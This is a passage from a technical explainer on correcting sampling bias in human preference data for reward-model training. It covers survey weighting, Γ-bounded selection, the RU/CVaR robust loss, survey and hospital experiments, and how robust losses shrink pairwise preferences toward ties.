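Weights also reduce precision, because the estimate relies more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the two-group example, CV² is 1/3, so 1,000 weighted labels give about as much precision as 750 equally weighted ones. This loss is small compared with the benefit of removing a bias of ten percentage points.

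The effective sample size falls quickly when a group is nearly absent. If Group 2 supplied only 10 of 1,000 labels, its weight would be 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. Those 10 labels would carry half the total weight, and the estimate would be even less reliable if they all came from one or two annotators.

Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on how much the groups disagree. If 80% of Group 1 and 70% of Group 2 prefer A, the population share is 75%, and the unweighted estimate is typically wrong by about five points, nearly all of it bias. The weighted estimate has no bias but is typically wrong by about seven points. A developer can reduce the variance by capping the largest weights or using multilevel regression, but both add some bias. Recruiting more people from Group 2 reduces the variance without adding bias.

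### Large surveys that stayed wrong after weighting

The US vaccine surveys show how much error can remain after weighting. The weighted Facebook survey matched the population by age and gender within each state, but not by education or race. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were still under-represented, so part of the survey's error came from a recorded trait that the weighting left out.

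The Household Pulse survey did correct for education. People with no more than a high school education made up 14% of its respondents in March 2021, and weighting raised this to the correct 39%. The unequal weights reduced about 75,000 responses to an effective sample of roughly 16,000, which would still have been ample without bias. Yet the survey's estimate of vaccination was still far too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that partisanship may have contributed, and that the survey may also have missed rural residents, who were less likely to be vaccinated. The weights did not adjust for rural residence.

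Better weights alone do not explain why the small Ipsos panel did well. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March samples using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This made the Ipsos estimate one point worse, leaving it two points too high, while the Facebook estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference must have come from who answered or how the questions were asked.

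The designers of the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that errors other than sampling bias also matter, and that a survey can be poor at one task but useful for another, such as following trends or comparing places. The evidence on comparing places is mixed, since the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March but 0.78 in May. The survey did badly on trends because it overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

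Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the same survey program's weighted estimates for India were 37 points too high on average, compared with 14 points for a much smaller survey. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official figures for adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points.

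The American errors were only a few percentage points in January 2021. Bradley and colleagues note that they could have grown later without any change in who answered. Once vaccination depended on personal choice instead of eligibility, willingness to be vaccinated may have become more closely linked to willingness to answer a survey. Researchers could detect the surveys' errors by comparing them with official vaccination counts, but developers have no such count of which responses a population prefers.

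## Training against the worst population within a bound

Since developers cannot measure the bias that weighting leaves behind, they have to assume a limit on it. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities of sample selection*, used such a limit to estimate a population average. They tried this method on needles collected by a syringe-testing program in New Haven, Connecticut. They assumed only that each needle's chance of entering the sample lay between two fixed values, then found the highest and lowest population averages consistent with the sample.

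Take ten measurements, equal to the ten losses in the earlier example:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.9

The sampled items have an average value of 0.64. Suppose each item had between a 10% and a 40% chance of entering the sample. An item with a 10% chance stands for ten items in the population, and an item with a 40% chance stands for 2.5. The population average would be highest, at 1.00, if the two largest items had a 10% chance and the others 40%. It would be lowest, at 0.40, if the four smallest had a 10% chance and the others 40%. A larger sample with the same spread of values would not narrow this range.

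Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities of sample selection*, narrowed the range by also assuming a property of the population's distribution, such as symmetry. Sahoo, Wager and colleagues used the idea to look for the best prediction rule instead of a range for an average.

### A limit on unrecorded selection

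Let x stand for everything recorded about a case and y for its outcome. In preference data, x would be the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's recorded characteristics, and y would be the annotator's choice. Let S = 1 mean that a member of the population enters the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues define conditional Γ-biased sampling by the requirement that, for every x and y,

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

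The denominator is the average chance of selection among people with the same recorded characteristics. The numerator is the chance for those among them who would give the answer y. With Γ = 2, people who would give a particular answer can be between half and twice as likely to enter the dataset as the average person with the same recorded characteristics. Within such a group, people who would give one answer can therefore be up to four times as likely to enter as people who would give another. The bound doesn't limit differences between people whose recorded characteristics differ, because weighting can correct those.

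Γ limits how strongly selection can depend on people's answers. An unrecorded trait can affect selection more strongly than this limit if it is only loosely related to what people prefer. In the two-group example, members of Group 1 are three times as likely to enter the pool as members of Group 2. But people who prefer A are only about 1.6 times as likely to enter as people who prefer B, because both groups include people with each preference. A Γ of 1.33 is enough to cover the bias on that pair.

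Bayes' rule turns the limit on selection into a limit on how far the answers themselves can differ. Write p(y | x) for the frequency of an answer in the data and q(y | x) for its frequency in the target population. Then

q(y | x) / p(y | x) = P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1 | x, y)

If people who hold a view are half as likely as average to enter the dataset, the view is twice as common in the population as in the data. The ratio on the left must therefore also lie between 1/Γ and Γ. Under a technical condition on how much the recorded characteristics may differ, Sahoo and colleagues also prove the converse, that any population whose ratios stay within these limits could have produced the data through some pattern of selection. The set of plausible populations is therefore exactly the set that the assumption allows.

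With this form of the limit, the method can account for a view that is rarer in the pool than it should be, but not for one that is missing altogether. If nobody in the pool with characteristics x gives a certain answer, its frequency in the data is zero, and multiplying it by any Γ still gives zero. For the same reason, the training data must include every kind of case that occurs in the target population.

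### The worst population

For a fixed model and a fixed value of x, the loss depends on the answer y. The worst population for this model makes high-loss answers as common as possible, up to Γ times their frequency in the data, and the others as rare as possible, down to 1/Γ times their frequency.

The frequencies must still add up to one, which determines where the dividing line falls. Let η be the fraction of the data with the lower losses. Then

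η/Γ + Γ(1 − η) = 1

Multiplying by Γ gives η + Γ² − Γ²η = Γ, so η(Γ² − 1) = Γ² − Γ and

η = Γ / (Γ + 1)

(The paper prints the first equation with η and 1 − η swapped, but its value for η is correct.) The high-loss part is then 1/(Γ + 1) of the data and Γ/(Γ + 1) of the worst population.

| Γ | High-loss part of the data | Its share of the worst population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
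| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 16 | 6% | 94% |

With Γ = 4, the dividing line in the list of ten losses falls after the eighth, so the two largest losses get a weight of 4 and the other eight get a weight of 1/4. The worst-case average is then (4 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 3.2) / 10 = 1.36. The CVaR of the worst 20% is higher, at 1.6, because it gives the other eight losses no weight. Under Γ-biased sampling, no answer that occurs in the data can be absent from the population.

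### The RU loss

The worst-case average can be split into two parts. Every case gets a weight of at least 1/Γ, and the cases in the high-loss part get an extra Γ − 1/Γ. Since that part is a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the data, the extra weight adds up to

(Γ − 1/Γ) / (Γ + 1) = 1 − 1/Γ

It falls entirely on the worst cases, whose average loss is the CVaR. Therefore

worst-case loss = (1/Γ) × average loss + (1 − 1/Γ) × CVaR

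where the CVaR covers the worst fraction 1/(Γ + 1). For the ten losses, this gives 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.36 again. With Γ = 1, the second term vanishes and only the ordinary average remains. With Γ = 16, the average loss has a weight of only 6%.

Written with a threshold α, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev is

CVaR = minimum over α of [α + (Γ + 1) × average of (L − α)₊]

Here L is the loss on a case, and (L − α)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds α, or zero if it does not. Substituting this into the worst-case loss and using (1 − 1/Γ)(Γ + 1) = Γ − 1/Γ gives the RU loss for a single case:

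L_RU = (1/Γ)L + (1 − 1/Γ)α + (Γ − 1/Γ)(L − α)₊

With Γ = 4, the average RU loss over the ten cases is 1.55 for a threshold of 0.5 and 1.44 for a threshold of 1.5. Its minimum is 1.36, at any threshold from 0.9 to 1.3. As with the CVaR alone, the developer can adjust the model and the threshold together.

In practice, this amounts to ordinary training with weights that depend on the current losses. A case is weighted by 1/Γ if its loss is below the threshold α and by Γ if its loss is above it. Training also updates α. With Γ = 4, a loss above α raises it four times as much as a loss below α lowers it, so the updates balance when one loss in five is above α.

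The right threshold can differ between cases, so Sahoo and colleagues make it a function, α(x), which estimates a quantile of the model's losses among cases with the same x. That quantile is close to the median when Γ is barely above 1, the 67th percentile when Γ = 2, and the 80th when Γ = 4. They train two neural networks together, one for the predictions and one for α(x). A single case isn't enough to estimate a percentile, so the second network has to use similar cases. Training on a preference dataset with one label per pair would depend heavily on this, because the network would have to estimate how much annotators disagree about one pair from the labels on other pairs.

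Sahoo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the best robust rule at nearly the same rate as ordinary regression approaches its target, so protection against bias need not require much more data. Their proof covers losses that depend only on the difference between a prediction and a numerical outcome, such as squared error, so it does not directly apply to log loss on preference labels. The RU formula still holds when labels take only two values, although the worst population is then somewhat different.

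If the original loss is convex in the prediction, the RU loss is convex in the prediction and the threshold together, so an optimizer that adjusts those values directly cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because their predictions depend nonlinearly on their parameters. If a large network fits every training label, the extra weight on the worst cases loses its effect, as ordinary weights do. Sahoo and colleagues therefore hold out part of the data and keep the version of the model with the lowest RU loss on it.

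### A separate limit for each case

A developer could instead apply the factor Γ to the joint frequency of x and y, which limits how much more common any combination of characteristics and answer may be in the population than in the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues call this the unconditional version. It needs only one threshold for the whole dataset, but it often protects against the wrong differences between the dataset and the population.

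They show the difference in a small example with squared error as the loss. A quarter of the cases have x = 0 and an outcome of either 4 or −4. The rest have x = 1 and an outcome of either 10 or −10. In both groups, the outcome is positive two-thirds of the time. For Γ = 1.2, their formulas give the following predictions.

| Training method | Prediction for x = 0 | Prediction for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
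| Ordinary | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Unconditional limit | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| Conditional limit | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Under the unconditional limit, the share of cases with x = 1 rises from 75% to 79% in the worst population because their errors are much larger. Among cases with x = 0, positive and negative outcomes become rarer in the same proportion, so the prediction for them does not change. If the sample had missed people with negative outcomes in both groups, the prediction for x = 0 would not account for them. The conditional limit applies to each group separately and makes both predictions more cautious.

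In one of their simulations, the unconditional version has almost no effect. An unrecorded trait gives a fifth of the cases higher outcomes, and the target population may contain more of them. For x above 6, the outcome is close to either 10 or −10 with equal probability, and nothing recorded helps to predict which. Unconditional training optimizes for a population with more of these unpredictable cases. The model can already identify them from x but can't predict their outcomes any better, so its predictions hardly change. Conditional training leaves the predictions for these cases alone and moves the others toward the outcomes of the under-sampled fifth.

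Preference data also mix easy and hard cases. Annotators may nearly all agree about a factual answer but split evenly over a poem. Training with an unconditional limit would tend to prepare the reward model for a population that asks for more poems, although the developer was worried about who judges the poems. A developer can usually measure how often users ask for poems, because the prompts are recorded.

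*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) makes the same argument for rules that assign people to a treatment. The mix of recorded characteristics in the target population is usually observable, so assuming the worst about it is needlessly cautious. The mix also doesn't affect which rule is best if the rule can treat each kind of person separately.

Some recent work on robust treatment rules still focuses on changes in the mix of people. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, defines the worst case as a change in people's recorded characteristics and holds the average effect of treatment fixed for each kind of person. In an experiment based on a Californian welfare-to-work program, with training and test data from different counties, robust rules did better than ordinary ones. Such rules are useful when a developer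 does not know where a system will operate, but they would not help with annotators whose tastes differ from the target population's even though they match it on every recorded characteristic.

### Models that cannot fit each case separately

With a conditional limit and a sufficiently flexible model, a developer does not need to know the target population's mix of recorded characteristics. The model can make the best worst-case prediction for each x, which does not depend on how common that x is.

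This no longer works if the model has to compromise between cases. Suppose the model in the small example must give the same prediction for x = 0 and x = 1. With Γ = 1.2, the best single prediction is 1.70 if three-quarters of the target population have x = 1, as in the data, but 1.40 if only half do. So the developer must multiply the RU loss on each case by the post-stratification weight for x, which is the frequency of that x value in the target population divided by its frequency in the data.

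Sahoo and colleagues prove that this weighted loss finds the best robust rule within a restricted class of models. The threshold function α(x) must remain flexible even if the model is simple, because the quantile of the model's losses can vary with x in a complicated way. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has large errors in some places and small ones in others.

Even a very large reward model is restricted in two ways. It gives each response a single score, so for responses A, B and C, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. It also usually gives the same scores whoever is judging, although x includes the annotator's age or country. Its scores are therefore a compromise between groups that disagree, and they depend on the size of each group.

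A developer who applies the RU loss to preference data therefore still needs the weights used for ordinary reweighting. With those weights, the bound Γ only has to cover disagreement between annotators and the population within each recorded group. The weights must also account for any difference between the prompts in the dataset and those that users write. If the developer does not know the target population's characteristics or its prompts, the guarantee for restricted models does not apply.

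### Loss or regret

One way to prepare for an unknown population is to minimize the largest possible loss. Lei and colleagues note that critics often find this kind of criterion too pessimistic, because it focuses on populations where every available choice does badly. An alternative is to minimize the largest regret, the difference between a rule's result and the best result any rule could achieve in the same population.

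The two criteria can give quite different predictions. In the small example with Γ = 1.2, the average outcome for cases with x = 1 could be anywhere from 2.00 to 4.44 in the target population. Minimax loss predicts 2.00, the bottom of the range, because outcomes are most evenly split in the population with that average, which makes them hardest to predict. Under squared error, regret depends only on the distance between the prediction and the true average, so minimax regret predicts the midpoint, 3.22, which is close to the ordinary prediction of 3.33.

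The RU loss uses the first criterion. It moves predictions toward the population that is hardest to predict, which need not be the most likely one. The bound would be correct whether the true average were 2.00 or 4.40. If it were 2.00, the robust prediction would be exactly right and the ordinary one would have an excess squared error of 1.78. If it were 4.40, the excess error would be 5.76 for the robust prediction and 1.14 for the ordinary one.

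### Predicting hospital stays

Sahoo and colleagues first tested the method on records of 19,571 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a hospital in Boston. The models used 20 attributes, mostly measurements from the first 24 hours, to predict how many days a patient would stay in intensive care. The researchers used 7,045 patients for training, 4,697 for deciding when to stop training and 7,829 for testing.

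The records had no known sampling bias to correct, so the researchers created one. They resampled the training and validation data by length of stay and left the test data unchanged. One version over-represented common lengths of stay, so a length that was originally four times as common as another became 16 times as common. The other version reversed the pattern, so that same length became only a quarter as common as the other. The models did not receive the resampling weights, so they could not directly undo the bias.

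The researchers trained robust models with values of Γ from 2 to 16 and measured their squared error on the unchanged test data, which served as the target population. The error fell as Γ rose but increased again once Γ was too large, so some protection helped, even though the method used no information about how the researchers had distorted the data. The experiment favored the method in one respect, because selection depended directly on the outcome, which is the kind of bias the method assumes. It shows that the RU loss can reduce the error from such a bias, but it did not measure how often real datasets have one.

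### From an online survey to a telephone survey

In the second experiment, the researchers used data that was already biased. They trained models on the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, the online census survey that had overestimated vaccination. Between 2% and 10% of the people invited responded. The target population came from the 2021 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a much higher response rate.

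| Data | Responses |
|---|---|
| Household Pulse, training | 403,636 |
| Household Pulse, validation | 269,091 |
| Household Pulse, test | 448,486 |
| Telephone survey, test only | 423,807 |

The models used 44 characteristics to predict a person's score on a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression. These included the person's age, income and education, as well as their state's unemployment rate and percentage of Republicans. People who feel anxious or depressed may be more or less likely to answer an online survey than others with the same characteristics, and the data could not show whether they were.

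Sahoo and colleagues tried both linear models and neural networks. The linear models had to trade off accuracy on different kinds of people, so this experiment also included versions with covariate weights. They estimated these weights by training a classifier to predict which survey a respondent came from, based on age, gender, education, income, and race or ethnicity. If the classifier puts the chance that a person came from the telephone survey at 75%, that person gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

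As with the hospital data, prediction error in the telephone survey fell as Γ rose and then grew again when Γ was too large. This is better evidence for the method's practical value, because the difference between the two surveys was real. But it is harder to say what the robust models were protecting against, because the telephone survey measured anxiety and depression with different questions from those that produce the score. The researchers had to convert one measure into the other, using 2018 data from Oregon, Tennessee, Ohio and Guam, where respondents had answered both sets of questions.

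An error in the conversion would look the same as a difference between the populations, and the same is true if people described their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a website. The RU loss may protect against these differences too, because it only limits how much the frequency of an outcome can change, whatever the reason. The result therefore does not establish that unrecorded selection was the main problem or that the best Γ measured its size.

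Neither experiment involved comparisons between responses, and both involved predicting a number, where a cautious prediction is a moderate value. The researchers could see which values of Γ worked because they had outcomes from the target population. A developer with representative preference labels could make the same check, but could also use those labels to correct the reward model directly. Without them, the developer has to choose Γ in advance. Too large a value can make the reward model worse than a smaller one would, and it gives more influence to mistaken labels because they often have high losses.

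## What the robust loss does to a pairwise comparison

Sahoo and colleagues predicted numbers, such as days in intensive care. A preference label has only two possible values, so the effect of the RU loss can be worked out by hand. The results below are derived from their definition of bounded selection and are not published findings.

### Which population shares the bound allows

Take one pair of responses and a group of people with the same recorded characteristics. As before, p is the share of the pool that prefers A and q is the share of the population. The bound Γ limits how much the frequency of each answer can differ between the two:

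p/Γ ≤ q ≤ Γp

(1 − p)/Γ ≤ 1 − q ≤ Γ(1 − p)

Both conditions must hold, so q lies between

max(p/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − p)) and min(Γp, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ)

With p = 0.70 and Γ = 1.5, the 30% of annotators who prefer B could represent between 20% and 45% of the population, so the population share q that prefers A is between 0.55 and 0.80. With Γ = 2, q is between 0.40 and 0.85.

The share preferring the less popular answer usually sets both limits, because a factor of Γ changes a small share by fewer percentage points than a large one. Near-unanimous preferences can barely change as a result. If 95% of the pool prefers A and Γ is 1.5, that share can only range from 92.5% to 96.7%.

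### The share nearest to a tie

If the score gap is g, the log loss is −log σ(g) on a label for A and −log σ(−g) on a label for B. The second loss exceeds the first by exactly g, so the average loss in the population is

−log σ(−g) − qg

The loss is highest at the smallest possible q when g is positive and at the largest possible q when g is negative. When g is zero, the loss is 0.693 whatever people prefer.

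Suppose q can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. For any positive gap, the worst population has q = 0.55, and the loss in that population is lowest when the predicted share σ(g) is also 0.55. For any negative gap, the worst population has q = 0.80, and raising the gap toward zero always lowers the loss. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest when the predicted share is 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20.

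With Γ = 2, q can range from 0.40 to 0.85, which includes 0.50. The loss is highest at q = 0.40 if the gap is positive and at q = 0.85 if it is negative. In both cases, moving the gap toward zero reduces this worst-case loss, so the best prediction is 0.50, which means equal scores for A and B.

In general, the RU loss leads the model to predict the possible share nearest to 0.5. This is a special case of a theorem that Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace back to 1979. When the set of plausible distributions is closed and convex, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. With two outcomes, entropy is highest at a share of 0.5 and falls steadily on either side.

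The table shows the effect on the pair from the two-group example, where p = 0.70. The last two columns give the average log loss if the population share is really 0.60, as in the example, or 0.80.

| Γ | Possible q | Robust prediction | Score gap | Loss if q = 0.60 | Loss if q = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.696 | 0.526 |
| 1.33 | 0.60–0.775 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
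| 1.5 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.678 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A Γ of 1.33 gives exactly the right answer if the population share is 0.60, because Γ then matches the size of the bias and 0.60 is the end of the range that the method covers. If the share is 0.80, the same setting raises the loss by 0.066, about three times the reduction it achieves at 0.60.

### Other robust methods follow the same rule

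Several recent methods apply worst-case training to preference labels, mostly within direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form, but uses a quantity called the margin instead of the score gap.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, allow the share p for each pair to move by up to √(ρp(1 − p)) in either direction, where ρ sets the amount of protection. For p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.1, the range is 0.555 to 0.845, close to the range for Γ = 1.5. They do not vary the prompts and responses because developers can observe and control those, whereas uncertainty about what people prefer may remain even with more data. They show that their loss equals the ordinary one plus a penalty on confident predictions. Unless ρ is large, the penalty is largest for pairs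 that divide people nearly evenly.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) treats each recorded label as certain and then allows up to a fraction ρ of them to flip, so the possible share runs from 1 − ρ to 1. The paper proves that the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which again corresponds to the share nearest to a tie, and that this margin falls to zero once ρ reaches one half. For rankings of more than two responses, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the worst-case ranking is the model's own ranking reversed.

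These methods assume different ranges of plausible shares. Any method that minimizes the worst-case log loss over a range containing the pool share will either move a flexible model's prediction toward 0.5 or leave it unchanged.

### When a preference disappears

If more than half of the pool prefers A, the robust prediction is 1 − Γ(1 − p) until it reaches 0.5. Setting the two equal gives the bound at which the preference vanishes:

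Γ = 1 / (2(1 − p))

| Pool share p | Γ at which the preference vanishes | Ordinary gap | Gap at Γ = 1.5 | Gap at Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 1.39 |

The robust loss shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, so it is not equivalent to dividing all the scores by a constant. At Γ = 1.5, a pair with a share of 0.9 keeps 79% of its gap, a pair with a share of 0.7 keeps 24%, and a pair with a share of 0.6 keeps none.

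Training with Γ = 2 therefore discards every preference held by less than 75% of the pool. On matters of taste, these could be most of the preferences the annotators were hired to provide. A trained network will still score the two responses in such a pair slightly differently, but which one scores higher may be accidental.

### Why the method cannot reverse a preference

The pool share p always lies within the range the bound allows, because the population might be just like the pool. If p is above 0.5, the point in the range nearest to 0.5 is between 0.5 and p. The robust loss can therefore weaken or erase the pool's preference for A, but cannot reverse it, however large Γ is.

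Consider the version of the two-group example in which only 10% of Group 2 prefers A. The pool share is 0.625, but most of the population prefers B, since q = 0.45. A Γ of 1.47 is large enough for the range to include the true share. By then the robust prediction has already stopped at 0.50, which it reached at Γ = 1.33. The average log loss in the population falls from 0.751 to 0.693, close to the minimum of 0.688, so the protection removes most of the damage from overconfidence. The reward model still has no reason to rank B first. (Minimax regret can cross the tie, but only if the developer also assumes a direction for the bias.)

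Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit for classifiers in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. They studied training against any population within a certain statistical distance of the data. They proved that if the model can represent any function, robust training with common losses such as log loss can produce the same decisions as ordinary training. If the model is judged only by its error rate, minimizing the worst-case error is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary error, unless the distance bound is so loose that the worst-case error reaches 100%.

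Their proof does not directly cover the RU loss. It concerns limits on the joint distribution of cases and labels and assumes a smooth measure of distance, whereas Γ imposes a hard cap within each case. The reason for the result is similar, though. The shift on one case does not constrain the shift on another, so the worst population has more of whatever the model gets wrong.

Hu and colleagues propose restricting the shift to changes in the proportions of known categories. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, ordinary training and unrestricted robust training both had an error rate of 30.4% under the worst plausible change in class proportions, while the restricted version had 19.1%. But the restricted version had a higher error rate on the original data, 18.7% instead of 15.3%.

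Requiring the worst-case mix of groups to be the same for every pair can reverse a preference. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset are of one type, on which 90% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 prefer A, and that on the other half 60% and 40% do. In a pool with 75% of its members from Group 1, the shares preferring A are 0.75 and 0.55. If any single mix is allowed, the worst one has 35% from Group 1, and the robust predictions are 0.51 and 0.47. The second prediction falls below 0.5 because the groups disagree more on the first type of pair, and that disagreement largely determines the mix. To use this restriction, a developer must know how each group judges each type of pair, and a developer who also knows the true proportions of the groups could reweight instead.

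Experiments with related methods also suggest that protecting each label separately does little for accuracy. A method that mainly narrows gaps has little scope to improve it. Jian and Yang trained a small language model on simulated preferences, then changed the mix of the two reward functions that generated the labels. Their protection against changed preferences, used alone, raised average accuracy from 82.9% to 83.3% and accuracy in the worst group from 78.2% to 80.0%. Their protection against changed prompts did better, reaching 85.0% and 83.0%, even though this test changed the preferences.

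### Training a reward model with the RU loss

In the algorithm below, r is the reward network and a is the network that supplies the threshold α for each pair.

```
Input:  comparisons, each with a prompt, responses A and B,
        the annotator's recorded characteristics z and a label;
        bound Γ; covariate weights w

Split the data by prompt into a training set and a held-out set
Initialize the reward network r and the threshold network a

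Repeat:
    For each comparison in a training batch:
        g    = r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected)
        L    = −log σ(g)
        α    = [a(prompt, A, B, z) + a(prompt, B, A, z)] / 2
        L_RU = L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)·α + (Γ − 1/Γ)·max(L − α, 0)
    Update r and a to reduce the average of w · L_RU

    At regular intervals:
        Compute the average of w · L_RU on the held-out set
        Save r and a if this is the lowest value so far

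Return the saved r
```

With Γ = 1, this is ordinary reward-model training. The threshold network is necessary only during training and can then be deleted.

The fifth line of the loop averages over both orders of the responses so that swapping A and B does not change α. Preference datasets often list the chosen response first, so without this averaging, the threshold network could use the order to identify the annotator's choice. It would then learn to set α equal to the loss on that label. The RU loss would equal the ordinary loss, and the protection would disappear without any error message.

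When early stopping uses the held-out RU loss, a poor score may reflect the threshold network rather than the reward network, because a badly fitted threshold raises the RU loss above the true worst-case loss. Splitting the data by prompt keeps the reward network from scoring well by memorizing prompts and responses.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) gives a simpler algorithm for training robust reward models. For each batch, the algorithm finds the weights that make the average loss highest while staying within a set distance of equal weighting, and updates the reward model with them. Reward models trained this way were more accurate on average on unfamiliar datasets, with marked gains on reasoning tasks. Like the unconditional limit described earlier, the limit on distance applies to the whole data distribution,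 so it mainly protects against a change in the tasks, not a change in how people judge the same pair.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for methods that train a language model directly on preference probabilities. Applying a risk measure such as CVaR across prompts affects only the course of training and leaves the solution for each prompt unchanged, whereas applying it across annotators, or across the rival responses that an answer must beat, changes the solution.

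### Splitting identical losses

Sahoo and colleagues prove their main theorem for continuous outcomes, where a threshold can separate exactly the worst 40% of losses from the rest. For a single pair, a reward model has only two possible losses, one for each label. If 70% of the pool prefers A and the model does too, the worst 40% of labels consists of the 30% for B and another 10% for A. All the labels for A have the same loss, so no threshold can separate that 10% from the other 60%.

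The general definition of CVaR deals with this by counting part of the tied group, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes as splitting an atom of probability. With Γ = 1.5, the labels for B get a weight of 1.5. One-seventh of the probability on A's labels also gets a weight of 1.5 and the rest gets 0.67, for an average of 0.79. A's share of the labels in the worst-case population is then 0.70 × 0.79 = 0.55, which matches the earlier calculation.

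A developer does not have to do this splitting, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is valid without any continuity assumption (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*). However, one way to check the threshold network no longer works. With continuous losses, 40% of them should be above α, but here α equals the loss on a label for A, so only 30% are.

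For a reward model flexible enough to fit each pair separately, an even simpler loss gives the same predictions without a threshold network. It is the ordinary log loss, plus (Γ − 1)|g| whenever the annotator chose the response with the lower score. With p = 0.70 and Γ = 1.5, its minimum is again at a predicted share of 0.55. However, if the reward model scores B higher on this pair, the simpler loss is in effect using 105% as the share of the population that prefers A. A flexible model would still correct its ranking, but one that has to compromise between pairs might not. The full RU loss is safer for such a model because it keeps the share within the possible range.

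### One label per pair

When each pair has a single label, the extra penalty in the simpler loss can fall to zero on every training pair. The penalty applies only when the label goes against the model's ranking, and a large network can learn to rank every training pair as its annotator did. The same problem appears in the range for q, because a single label for A looks like a pool share of 100%, and multiplying B's share of zero by any value of Γ still gives zero.

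Kim and colleagues find the same for their method, which reduces exactly to ordinary DPO when every pair has one yes-or-no label. The rule in *TPO* instead penalizes large margins in favor of the recorded choice, so even a perfectly memorized label has a finite best margin, which is 2.94 if 5% of labels might flip. This prevents extreme confidence, but the rule treats a label on a disputed poem the same as a label on an arithmetic problem.

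Two or three labels per pair do not solve the problem. If 70% of the pool prefers A, three random annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and a network that memorizes those labels will predict a unanimous preference. Γ adjusts the share that the network predicts, so the RU loss works only if the network generalizes from similar pairs instead of memorizing labels.

A developer can also estimate the shares separately and train on the estimates. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the votes of several annotators, asking a language model for a preference score, or converting an existing reward model's scores into probabilities. The last two make training cheaper but introduce the biases of another model, which may have learned from an equally skewed pool of annotators.

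They also offer the option of smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε for a small ε. Combined with the bound, this gives a robust prediction of 1 − Γε as long as that is above 0.5. An ε of 0.1 with Γ = 2 has the same effect as an ε of 0.2 with no bound, so one can no longer use the labels to distinguish selection bias from a general distrust of annotators. Smoothing also assumes the same amount of disagreement about every pair.

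The extra influence of mistaken labels can also make training unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that when extreme losses are common enough, there is a small but unavoidable chance that a single observation changes which model CVaR training selects. A developer who saves the model with the lowest held-out RU loss should check that the choice does not depend on a few comparisons.

### One score for every user

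A reward model that gives each response the same score for everyone averages over groups, so the RU loss needs the covariate weights w. Suppose the dataset records group membership in the original two-group example, and the developer sets Γ = 1.25 for the remaining bias within each group. The lowest possible share for A is then 0.75 in Group 1 and 0.32 in Group 2. Without weights, training averages these shares in the pool's proportions, and the model predicts 0.64, still above the true share of 0.60. With weights for an evenly divided population, it predicts 0.54, somewhat below the true share.

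Reweighting can also reverse which response is preferred, which the bound cannot do. If only 10% of Group 2 prefers A, reweighting alone lowers A's share from 0.625 to 0.45 and puts B ahead. Adding a Γ of 1.25 within each group moves the prediction to 0.48, so B is still ahead, but by less.

Most pairs of responses are never compared directly, so their ranking depends on scores learned from other comparisons, and the robust loss can reverse it. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to C, 60% prefer C to D, and 68% prefer B to D, but nobody compares A with B. Ordinary training scores A 0.81 above D and B 0.75 above D, so A ranks slightly above B. At Γ = 1.25, the robust loss reduces both 60% preferences to ties, which gives A the same score as D. B still scores 0.41 above D, so the robust reward model ranks B above A.

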